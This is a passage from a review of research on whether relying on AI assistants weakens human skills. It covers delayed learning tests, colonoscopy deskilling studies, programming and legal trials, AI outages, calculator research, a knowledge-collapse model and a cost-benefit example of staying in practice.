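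*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no sign that using AI harmed people's later performance without it. Adults with less education kept a modest part of their gains. But the follow-up questions came straight after the main task and did not require people to apply the same skills to a new task. The paper therefore describes the gains as carrying over, not as learning.

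### Tests after days or weeks

A delayed test avoids much of the disruption that people may feel when an assistant disappears. The Middlebury test, given a week later, is one example. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports another, from a trial with 55 programming students. The 29 who had used AI got better marks for their programs, averaging 0.89 against 0.69 for the others, but they remembered less about what they had submitted. On a quiz straight afterwards, they averaged 0.41 against 0.53 for the others. After 48 hours, the averages were 0.39 and 0.52.

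The gap hardly changed in those two days, so the AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. The gap also can't have been just a momentary reaction to losing the assistant. However, the quiz tested students' memory of their own work, with one question asking them to recall a line of their code, and people remember less of a program they did not write. The result doesn't show that the AI users became worse at programming, and how AI affects professional software developers is a separate question.

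*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports the trial with the longest delay before testing. Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and he asked the others to avoid AI assistants. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5%, and the others 68.5%, a medium to large gap (*d* = 0.68).

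The ChatGPT group had also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5. He argued that AI therefore does harm beyond reducing study time. That may be right, but students reported their own hours, and those who studied longer may have differed in other ways. For someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT, the time it saves is part of its effect.

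The study has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, although similar numbers dropped out of each group. Nobody checked whether the control group avoided AI. The article says both that each student received one topic and that everyone studied the same set of topics. Because the test covered the whole set, it is unclear how many questions dealt with material a particular student had prepared.

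Barcaui also claims that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he can't know this because he did not test anyone immediately after they studied. His graph of forgetting starts both groups at 100% and curves smoothly down to their scores on day 45. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less, as the programming students did.

Taken at face value, the delayed tests show losses after 48 hours and 45 days, and a likely gain after a week. They suggest that the effects of using AI can outlast the session. They don't measure how well people reason after months of daily use.

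### Brain recordings and surveys

The best-known study of AI and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People wrote essays while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. For three sessions, one group used a chatbot, another used a search engine, and a third used no tool. In a fourth session, people who had used the chatbot wrote unaided, and people who had written unaided used the chatbot.

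The researchers reported that the chatbot group's brain activity and essays showed signs of weaker engagement, and that engagement did not fully recover when people wrote alone. They concluded that prolonged use might impair learning, an effect they called "cognitive debt".

*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) criticises the study for having few participants for the number of comparisons the researchers made. A significant effect found in a small study is more likely to be a false alarm. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately from their essays in the fourth session. In one place it says people who had switched from the chatbot to writing alone did better, and in another it says those who had switched the other way did. The comment also finds problems with the EEG analysis and says that the paper gives too little detail for others to reproduce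 it easily.

Even a flawless recording of brain activity would not show whether people had lost any skill, because activity can also be lower when someone makes less effort or the task has become easier. People who had written three essays alone had also had practice that the chatbot users missed, which could again explain a difference between them in the fourth session. The study is a reason to run a larger trial that measures how well people write, but it is not good evidence of lasting harm.

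Surveys have the advantage of covering people's ordinary use of AI. Gerlich's survey of 666 people linked frequent AI use to lower critical thinking, and according to Riva and colleagues, cognitive offloading statistically mediated the link. That pattern would appear if offloading weakened people's thinking, but also if people who dislike hard thinking offload more. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use AI in knowledge work. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The respondents were describing their own effort, and they may have been right to think less hard about tasks that AI does well.

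## Do workers lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI does part of the job?

Trials that remove an AI assistant have mostly tested students and online volunteers who had used it for an hour or less, whereas workers may use one for years. Workers who had their skills long before the assistant arrived risk losing them (deskilling), and their newer colleagues risk never gaining them (never-skilling).

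After four Polish clinics started using AI, their experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it, but doctors at a Japanese hospital showed no such decline over three years. Newcomers who let AI do their thinking seem to learn less, although the evidence covers three months at most. The few studies of people working without their usual AI tools mostly report delays and lower standards, though some workers kept part of the gains they had made with the tool.

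### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Computer-aided detection software marks possible growths on the video during the examination.

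Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published the first study of how doctors perform colonoscopies without AI software after they have started using it (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Four clinics introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

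| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the software arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| The same, per 1,000 patients | 284 | 224 |
| Advanced adenomas, per 1,000 patients | 62 | 63 |
| Patients with cancer, per 1,000 | 8 | 12 |

Doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (confidence interval 16 to 105). They found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the ones they missed were probably smaller and at an earlier stage. Only 14 patients had cancer, too few to tell whether the cancer detection rate changed.

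Other things changed between the two periods, including the patients. Men, who are more likely to have adenomas, made up 45% of the later group and 38% of the earlier one, which should have raised the detection rate. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds. The unadjusted ratio was 0.73, so the differences they measured don't explain the fall.

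Differences the researchers did not measure might explain the fall in detection. Zhou points out that the article doesn't make clear whether every later patient was assigned at random to an examination without AI. If doctors steered patients who seemed likely to have adenomas towards the days with AI, the detection rate on the other days would have fallen even if the doctors' skills had not changed. The study also had no clinics that went without the software over the same months to show whether detection was falling anyway.

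Another possibility is that the doctors hurried. They do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, and the study did not report how long that took. A doctor who searches for a minute less because the day's examinations feel routine has changed her behaviour without losing her skill. The 19 doctors also each did too few colonoscopies for the researchers to analyse their results individually, so a few doctors could account for most of the fall.

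If the software did cause the fall, it probably did so by changing how the doctors looked at the screen. Ordinary skill decay is unlikely because they kept doing colonoscopies throughout, with and without AI, and after decades of practice three months should make little difference. Zhou cites an earlier experiment in which people's eyes travelled less over the video when detection software was running. Someone who gets used to waiting for a mark may search less actively when no marks appear. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Budzyń's team suggests that continuous exposure to AI leaves clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Doctors might return to their old habits within days of the software's removal, but nobody has tested this.

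Any loss of skill should be weighed against what the software finds while it works. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 447 of every 1,000 patients with the software and 367 without. If the gain and the loss were both real at the same clinic, patients would lose much less during an outage of a few days a year than they gained from the software on the other days. Budzyń's team suggests that some doctors in the unaided arms of those trials may already have been used to the software and performed worse as a result, in which case the trials would overstate its benefit. The benefit also varies from place to place. Zhou's own hospital tried a similar device for three months, found no significant difference, and did not continue with it.

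### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed the detection software in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers matched each patient examined with the software to a similar patient examined without it, which left 2,356 patients in each group.

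They tracked performance with a running total that changes direction when doctors begin to do better or worse. They also grouped the doctors by their detection rates from before the software arrived. Without the software, doctors who had started at 25% or above improved over the three years, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. Both the Japanese and the Polish doctors regularly worked without the software, so that practice doesn't explain why only the Japanese doctors kept their skills. The length of the studies may matter more, though this is only a guess. Doctors' skills could drop in the first few months, then recover as they get used to switching between working with and without the software. The Polish study would then have caught the drop, while a three-year trend would mostly show the recovery.

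The Japanese study also has weaknesses. All the doctors had access to the software, so it can't show whether they would have improved as much, or more, without it. The researchers excluded about 70% of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy in those years, and they excluded examinations by novices. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included people who had developed the software. It also says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. That is hard to reconcile with Zhou's account, in which all 19 doctors were experienced and there were too few examinations to compare them individually.

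Henry and East (2026) raised a different concern, based on the Japanese data. Doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the group examined without the software. Henry and East suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones.

*Reply to Henry and East* reports cancer rates of 1.8% without the software and 0.7% with it. The rates for high-grade adenomas, those closest to becoming cancer, were 4.6% without it and 3.0% with it. Okumura's team argued that the numbers were small and that the cancers, which averaged about 2 centimetres across, were large enough for a doctor to see without software. More of the sicker patients had probably ended up in the rooms without it.

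The percentages in the reply don't match its counts. It lists 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas in the group without the software, which would be 1.3% and 3.4% of 2,356 patients. Going by the counts, the two groups had nearly the same number of high-grade adenomas (79 without the software and 72 with it), but the group without it still had about twice as many cancers (31 against 16).

This dispute is about what the software does while it is running, so it has little bearing on whether doctors lose skill, but it does matter for how researchers measure skill. A patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same in the detection rate as a patient with several large ones, so the rate could hold steady even if doctors got worse at finding the growths most likely to kill.

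*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a much larger American study, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies in hospitals for military veterans. Forty-two randomly selected sites received AI detection devices, and 97 others served as controls. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a gain of about 49 patients per 1,000 relative to the controls.

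The study compared sites where a device was available with sites where it wasn't. The published results include no unassisted test of the doctors who had become used to the device. If their unaided detection had dropped, the gain from the device would have hidden it. The study is good evidence that patients benefit while the device works, but it doesn't show what happens when the device fails.

### After a decade of automation

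The endoscopists still performed the whole examination, and the software only pointed things out. Skill losses should be greater when a tool takes over a task completely. In a 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. Scientific American reports that when the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

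That result fits Tatel's meta-analysis, given how long the accountants had gone without practice. People can partly undo this kind of loss by relearning. One group can't show how common such losses are, but the case shows that people can spend ten years working in a profession every day and still forget parts of it.

In an American survey published in June 2026, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be worried without having noticed any loss in their own skills.

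### Developers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the most informative experiment on people learning a new skill. They recruited 52 software developers who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code with Trio. One was a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones.

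Half of the developers had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could see their code and produce a complete correct answer on request. All the developers then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could, and everyone earned the same $150.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the effect is fairly large (*d* = 0.74), and a gap this big would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. All 26 of them completed the second task, while four of those without AI ran out of time.

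The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to diagnose them. If this holds for larger projects, people who learn with an assistant will be weakest at the skill they need when its code is wrong.

This is never-skilling, because nobody in the study knew Trio beforehand. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. This supports Greengrass's point about senior doctors facing an unfamiliar disease.

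Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers who had AI into six patterns of use.

| What the developer did | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors over and over | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
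| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI. So about half of the people who had the assistant account for the whole gap between developers with and without it. The slowest group also learned the least. They repeatedly asked the assistant to debug their code without working out what was wrong.

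As in Liu's experiments, however, people chose how to use the assistant. Some of these groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the differences.

The quiz came minutes after the coding, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a few more projects. Shen and Tamkin suspect that newer tools could do more harm. Some developers spent several minutes rereading the task to decide what to ask the chat assistant, which may have taught them something. They wouldn't need to do that with an AI agent that writes the program from a single instruction.

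Their early trial runs also show how hard it is to keep a control group from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter instructions. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings. Nobody checked in Barcaui's study, so some students in the control group may well have used AI too, which would make the measured harm smaller than the real harm.

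### Trainee doctors and junior lawyers

Ke and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of never-skilling to medical training and, according to a summary by Riva and colleagues, use the term "false proficiency" for trainees who perform well with AI but have not acquired the underlying competence. A supervisor who sees only aided work cannot tell whether a trainee has that competence. An editorial on the American veterans' study makes the same point about colonoscopy, where trainees could come to rely on the device and it could hide their weakness until someone takes it away.

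There is little direct evidence from trainees, and it is mixed. Okumura's reply cites a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reported that trainees who began with computer-aided detection had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study used past records, so the trainees who had the software may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, when the software marks a flat, pale growth that a trainee had overlooked, it shows her what such growths look like. Whether she learns from this probably depends on whether she searches for herself before the mark appears.

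There is better evidence from law. David Autor, an economist, and colleagues ran a three-month randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. The plan they filed with the American Economic Association's RCT Registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes tests in which junior and expert lawyers draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI. The lawyers repeat the tests three months later. Raters mark the work without knowing which lawyers had AI.

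In The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), AI raised the quality of lawyers' work by about a third of a standard deviation, and junior lawyers improved the most. On the later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical senior lawyer who had used AI would beat about two-thirds of the senior lawyers who hadn't.

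Unlike the developers, the junior lawyers who had used AI did no worse on average than those who hadn't, so the trial is not evidence that AI stopped them learning. But AI did not speed up their learning either, even though their assisted drafts had improved most. A partner who judged them by those drafts would have been wrong about who was becoming a better lawyer.

Senior lawyers may have gained more because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were good and why, and add the good ones to what they already knew. A junior lawyer may just see a finished paragraph. This explanation is plausible, but the trial was not designed to prove it, and splitting 133 people by seniority leaves fairly small groups.

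An experiment outside any workplace suggests that effort may matter too. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 1,174 adults in Argentina worked out why a fictional business had a problem and wrote to their boss about it. People who used the AI heavily wrote good replies whether or not they put in much effort. But on the follow-up questions, which they answered without AI, they did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the task. Here, too, people chose how hard to work, so effort may not be what caused the difference.

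Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants without technical training used AI for data science. The consultants' new technical abilities disappeared when they lost access to the AI, so Wiles and colleagues compared it to an exoskeleton. The consultants may not have been trying to learn data science. Relying on AI can be sensible for a task that someone does twice a year, as long as the employer doesn't count on them to do it during an outage.

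### When the tool stops working

Outages can test workers' skills in a way laboratories can't, because people are doing their real jobs and didn't volunteer to lose the tool. In the best study of this kind, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced gained about 30%. Riva and colleagues report that the agents kept part of their gains when the assistant went down.

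The agents were faster during outages than before they ever had the assistant, so they had apparently learned from it rather than lost skills. They deal with the same problems repeatedly, and the company had trained the assistant on text from its best performers, so they saw good answers to common questions many times. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial met each idea only once, which would help explain why the two studies differ.

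The outage result has limits. Customers who call during an outage may have easier or harder problems than usual, and the number of issues resolved per hour only partly measures how well an agent handled them. The most skilled agents gained little speed from the assistant, and the quality of their work declined slightly while they had it. Brynjolfsson's finding is good evidence that using AI at work doesn't always make people worse at their jobs when the AI is unavailable, but it doesn't show that the same would be true of a job in which every case is new.

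In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes what appears to be the same research, and reports that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, and that less experienced users improved. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* describes the opposite pattern, with the gap widening in favour of experienced users. Because the two accounts conflict, it is unclear how the ban affected beginners. ChatGPT was also only a few months old, so few programmers had used it long enough to lose any skill.

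Neither study describes what people do when they lose their assistant. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day at times when they wanted to use the AI, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

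Many of them put work off. One admitted postponing things until the study was over, and another gave up organising information she would normally have given to the AI. Some accepted lower standards. A graduate student who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that they didn't need to be perfect. People found ordinary web searches surprisingly laborious and underestimated how long their tasks would take. As a result, the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked late.

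People could have asked a colleague instead, but several avoided it. One feared looking like someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. Two who did ask found that people could be more helpful than the AI. In an outage, a team may therefore have enough skill between them to manage, even if some members have little on their own.

A few comments do suggest missing skills. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", which he blamed on copying code back and forth without understanding it. A student said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. All ten thought language models had held back their skills.

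Oh and colleagues attribute the disruption to people having arranged their work around instant help, and don't treat it as evidence of lost skill. Their data can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody tested what the ten participants could do before they began using AI or graded the work they produced without it. Participants also knew they would get the AI back after four days, which made it easy to postpone work. In a real outage, they might postpone even more if they expected it to last an hour, but they would have to do the work themselves if it lasted a month.

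Some participants also liked parts of the experience. They understood their work better when they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and felt more strongly that the result was theirs. One researcher concluded that she didn't need to be able to write code without AI, since coding wasn't central to her job.

Organisations can ask these questions before an outage forces them to. In *AI Resilient Future of Work*, Vedant Das Swain and Koustuv Saha propose that an organisation choose a workplace where people use AI, imagine an event that removes it (a budget cut, an outage, a new privacy rule or a dispute with the supplier), and work through what would happen next. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, covered the proposal in *What Happens at Work When the AI Goes Away?* (2026).

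The paper contains no measurements, and its examples are fictional. In one, a junior compliance analyst has spent two years reviewing risk assessments that AI drafted. When the system is suspended because of an audit, she struggles to write one herself. Her case resembles the accountants', except that she may never have been good at drafting.

In another example, a care home for older people can no longer afford the AI it uses to plan care and schedule staff. The staff try to return to their old way of working, but they can't easily rebuild it because it depended on spreadsheets, handwritten logs and what particular employees knew. Testing each worker separately would miss this problem, because a nurse might remember how to write a care plan but not know where anyone recorded which residents need help at night.

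## Which skills are worth keeping?

The care home could protect itself by having nurses write some care plans by hand each month. That would take time away from residents, and planning is only one of the jobs that software now does for the staff. People and workplaces can't stay in practice at everything a machine can do, so they have to let some skills go.

The skills most worth keeping are those people need for work that can't wait, those they use to catch a tool's mistakes, and those that other skills depend on. Practising a skill may also add to shared knowledge, but the argument for keeping skills for that reason is still theoretical.

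### The case for letting go

People have often dropped skills when a tool made them unnecessary, and someone has usually objected. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* traces today's worry about AI back to Socrates, who warned in Plato's account that writing could weaken memory and understanding. He may have been right about memory, since people who can write things down have less reason to memorize long texts, but few of us would give up writing to get that ability back.

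Philosophers have made the more radical argument that a tool can be part of its user's mind. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has an impaired memory, so he looks up the address in his notebook. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* explains Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that both of them already believe the museum is on 53rd Street. If so, asking how well Otto manages without his notebook is a little like asking how well Inga would manage without part of her brain.

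Clark applied this thinking to generative AI in 2025. Riva and colleagues also accept that people have always been hybrid thinking systems, but they say it takes evidence to show whether a particular tool extends someone's abilities or replaces them.

The argument works best for tools that people can count on. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* says the theory is about when a "reliably and functionally integrated" resource counts as part of someone's thinking. An AI assistant that the provider can change overnight, or that stops working in an outage, fits that description less well than a notebook. But even a tool that doesn't count as part of the mind may be easier to protect than the skill it replaced. Otto, for example, would do better to photocopy his notebook than to train his memory. Riva and colleagues make a similar point about organisations. They think whether people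 or machines hold the knowledge matters less than whether the organisation can reach it, check it and pass it on.

People who let a skill go may also lose nothing else. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separate skills such as arithmetic or flying from the basic abilities that all skills draw on, such as working memory and selective attention. They think the basic abilities may be more resilient than skills, because training hardly changes them. People who train on memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks and at little else.

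That is reassuring, but even if practice doesn't raise basic abilities, decades of disuse could still lower them. Cash and colleagues point out that schooling seems to change these abilities modestly, and they leave open whether long-term offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could do the same. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model reasoning and knowledge as contributing to each other. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough, the two can no longer settle at a healthy level. They call irreversible decline a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that real people fit those conditions.

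### What happened with calculators

Calculators are the best-studied example of a tool that took over something schools taught. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 reports on their use in school mathematics. In almost every grade, average students who used calculators alongside traditional lessons got better at pencil-and-paper work, in both exercises and problem solving. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills.

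*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 later studies. In the studies that did not allow calculators on tests, students in all grades who had used them in lessons did better at solving problems. Low-ability students and average high school students also did better at calculating by hand. Calculators neither helped nor harmed the hand calculation of high-ability students or of average students up to Grade 8.

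So students can use a tool in lessons for years without losing the skill it replaces, at least under the conditions in these studies. The main condition was that teachers kept teaching arithmetic in the traditional way. Neither meta-analysis shows what would happen if a school handed out calculators and stopped teaching arithmetic that way.

Age may matter too, given Hembree's result for Grade 4. A 2018 review of mathematics teaching for children aged 9 to 14, commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, and the Nuffield Foundation, similarly recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils use them more often so that they learn when a calculator is worth using. Teachers also need to show pupils how to use calculators well, for example by estimating an answer before working it out exactly.

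Ellington found too little data to say whether students kept their skills over time or could apply them elsewhere. The calculator studies therefore provide evidence about children who are still learning, but very little about adults who haven't done long division in 30 years.

They also contrast with Bastani's trial in Turkey, where students who practised with an open chatbot did worse in the exam. Those students also had traditional lessons, so the teaching can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a calculator does the sum but leaves the student to work out which sum to do, while the chatbot could do the whole problem. *The extended hollowed mind* similarly treats the comparison with calculators as fair when people hand over a procedure or look something up, but misleading when they hand over the reasoning that combines information into a judgement. No trial has compared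 the two tools directly, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### Deciding what to keep

For many jobs, outages are a weak reason to keep a skill. A translator whose software is down for an hour can answer emails and translate later. Keeping a skill matters much more when the work can't wait and no substitute is at hand, as when a pilot has to land or a nurse has to start chest compressions.

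Wrong answers are a stronger reason to keep a skill in most jobs, because they come without warning. Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Someone who types 190 × 52 when she means 19 × 52 will get 9,880. If she can estimate that the answer should be about 1,000, she will notice the mistake even if she has forgotten how to do long multiplication, so estimation is the skill she needs to keep.

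For some tasks, checking an assistant's work takes much of the same skill as doing the work. To check whether a summary leaves out something important, a person has to read the document, and a doctor may need to know nearly as much to check a diagnosis as to make one. In these cases, people who give up the skill also lose most of their ability to catch errors.

A skill may also be worth learning because other skills depend on it, even if people rarely use it later. The developers who learned Trio with an assistant were weakest at finding faults, which they would need to do to build anything larger. A child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, but an accountant who has half forgotten fractions has already learned the skills that depend on them. Schools therefore have good reason to teach some skills that employers needn't pay anyone to maintain.

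### Could good advice erode what everyone knows?

People might also need to keep practising because others benefit. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) used an economic model to develop this idea in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. The model is purely theoretical, as they acknowledge, and they did not estimate how close any real profession is to the outcomes they describe.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and context-specific knowledge about the case at hand. How a disease works is general knowledge, while one patient's symptoms are context-specific. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about that patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. Because that addition almost entirely benefits other people, she considers only the benefit to herself of learning about the patient when she decides how hard to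 work.

An AI assistant then arrives that gives accurate advice about individual cases. The doctor sensibly makes less effort, and her decisions improve, but she and her colleagues now add less to general knowledge. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. Let *X*₀ be the stock of general knowledge today, *A* what people's effort adds, and *S* how much the world changes before the next period. The next stock, *X*₁, is given by

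1/*X*₁ = 1/(*X*₀ + *A*) + *S*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the stock is 1, people add 1, and *S* is 0.5. Then 1/*X*₁ = 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, so the stock stays at 1. If AI leads people to add only 0.5, the stock falls to about 0.86. If they keep adding 0.5, it eventually settles at about 0.78.

But they may not keep adding 0.5. In the model, advice about a case is worthless to someone who lacks the general knowledge to apply it. As general knowledge shrinks, people therefore gain less from learning about individual cases, and they cut their effort again. Whether this cycle stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how much people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. With an elasticity of 4, a 1% fall in the reward for a little more effort reduces effort by about 4%.

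The model's behaviour also changes when the elasticity passes 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people cut their effort only to about half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they cut their effort to about an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge shrinks towards nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. With an elasticity above 4, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge can still avoid collapse as long as the AI isn't too accurate. Above a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses however much the community starts with.

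Below 4 there is no collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. Past some level of accuracy, further gains make people worse off, because they lose more from the decline in general knowledge than they gain from better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice, if necessary after temporarily banning it while knowledge recovers. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think this is politically infeasible. Finding better ways to pool what people learn, such as public forums, always helps in the model and would be much easier to defend.

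Several of the basic model's assumptions are open to challenge. A patient who takes the right pill gets better whether or not she understands the disease, so advice about one case can be valuable to someone with little general knowledge. The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AI can already produce new results in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. In a version by Acemoglu and colleagues where AI does add knowledge, general knowledge never disappears completely, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and don't overlap, which leaves out older people who could pass on what they know, and argues that including them would change the main results.

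Nobody has measured the elasticity either. Kallel and El Louadi want researchers to measure it, but they define it as how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 refers to how effort responds to the reward for it. One measure would have to be converted into the other before anyone could say whether a profession is above or below the threshold.

The closest real evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. The model predicts this drop, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. They may also be using the time they save to work on harder problems, and sharing what they learn.

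Still, the problem the model describes can arise without a collapse. If other people get much of the benefit when someone practises a skill, she and her employer will tend to put too little time into it. Compulsory training in the professions already partly addresses this. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (MIT Stone Center, 2026), a plain-language summary of the model, gives professions with such training as a case in which AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it.

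### Counting the cost

For most workplaces, the main question is whether practice is worth the time it takes. In an example with invented figures, an office of ten people loses its AI tool for 20 working hours a year. If the staff are in practice, the office loses $250 less in each of those hours, which saves $5,000 a year. Staying in practice takes each person 12 hours a year at $60 an hour, or $7,200 for all ten. Counting only outages, practice costs $2,200 a year more than it saves, and the tool would have to be down for about 29 hours a year for the office to break even.

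Now suppose the tool also makes 50 significant errors a year, and staff who keep in practice catch 20 percentage points more of them than staff who don't. That is ten more errors caught. If each would have cost $1,000, practice saves another $10,000 a year.

| | Calculation | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Saved during outages | 20 hours × $250 | 5,000 |
| Saved by catching mistakes | 50 × 20% × $1,000 | 10,000 |
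| Cost of practice | 10 people × 12 hours × $60 | −7,200 |
| Net benefit | | 7,800 |

Outages and errors together justify the practice, but outages alone don't. The assumed 20-point improvement in catching errors may be too high. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers were right about 26 points more often than inexperienced ones when the software misled them, but that gap reflects years of work, and 12 hours of practice a year may achieve much less. Practice would still break even in this office if it raised the share of errors staff catch by only 4.4 points. An office that wants to use this calculation should first measure the improvement by planting some mistakes and seeing who finds them.

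The calculation leaves out rare, long outages. Suppose the tool disappears for two working weeks, or 80 hours, once in 20 years. That averages only four hours a year, worth $1,000 at the same rate. Staff can put off most work for an afternoon but not for two weeks, so being in practice might save ten times as much per hour in a long outage. That would add $10,000 a year to the benefit, twice as much as all the ordinary outages. Nobody can estimate such figures well, which is one reason governments list the functions a country can't do without instead of relying on averages.

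It also assumes that everyone needs the skill. If two specialists could cover an outage for the whole office, practice would cost only $1,440 a year. But nobody could cover an outage if both were away or had left, and the other eight people would be no better at noticing mistakes in their own work. Relying on specialists is therefore riskier for tasks where the main danger is an unnoticed error than for tasks where it is an outage.

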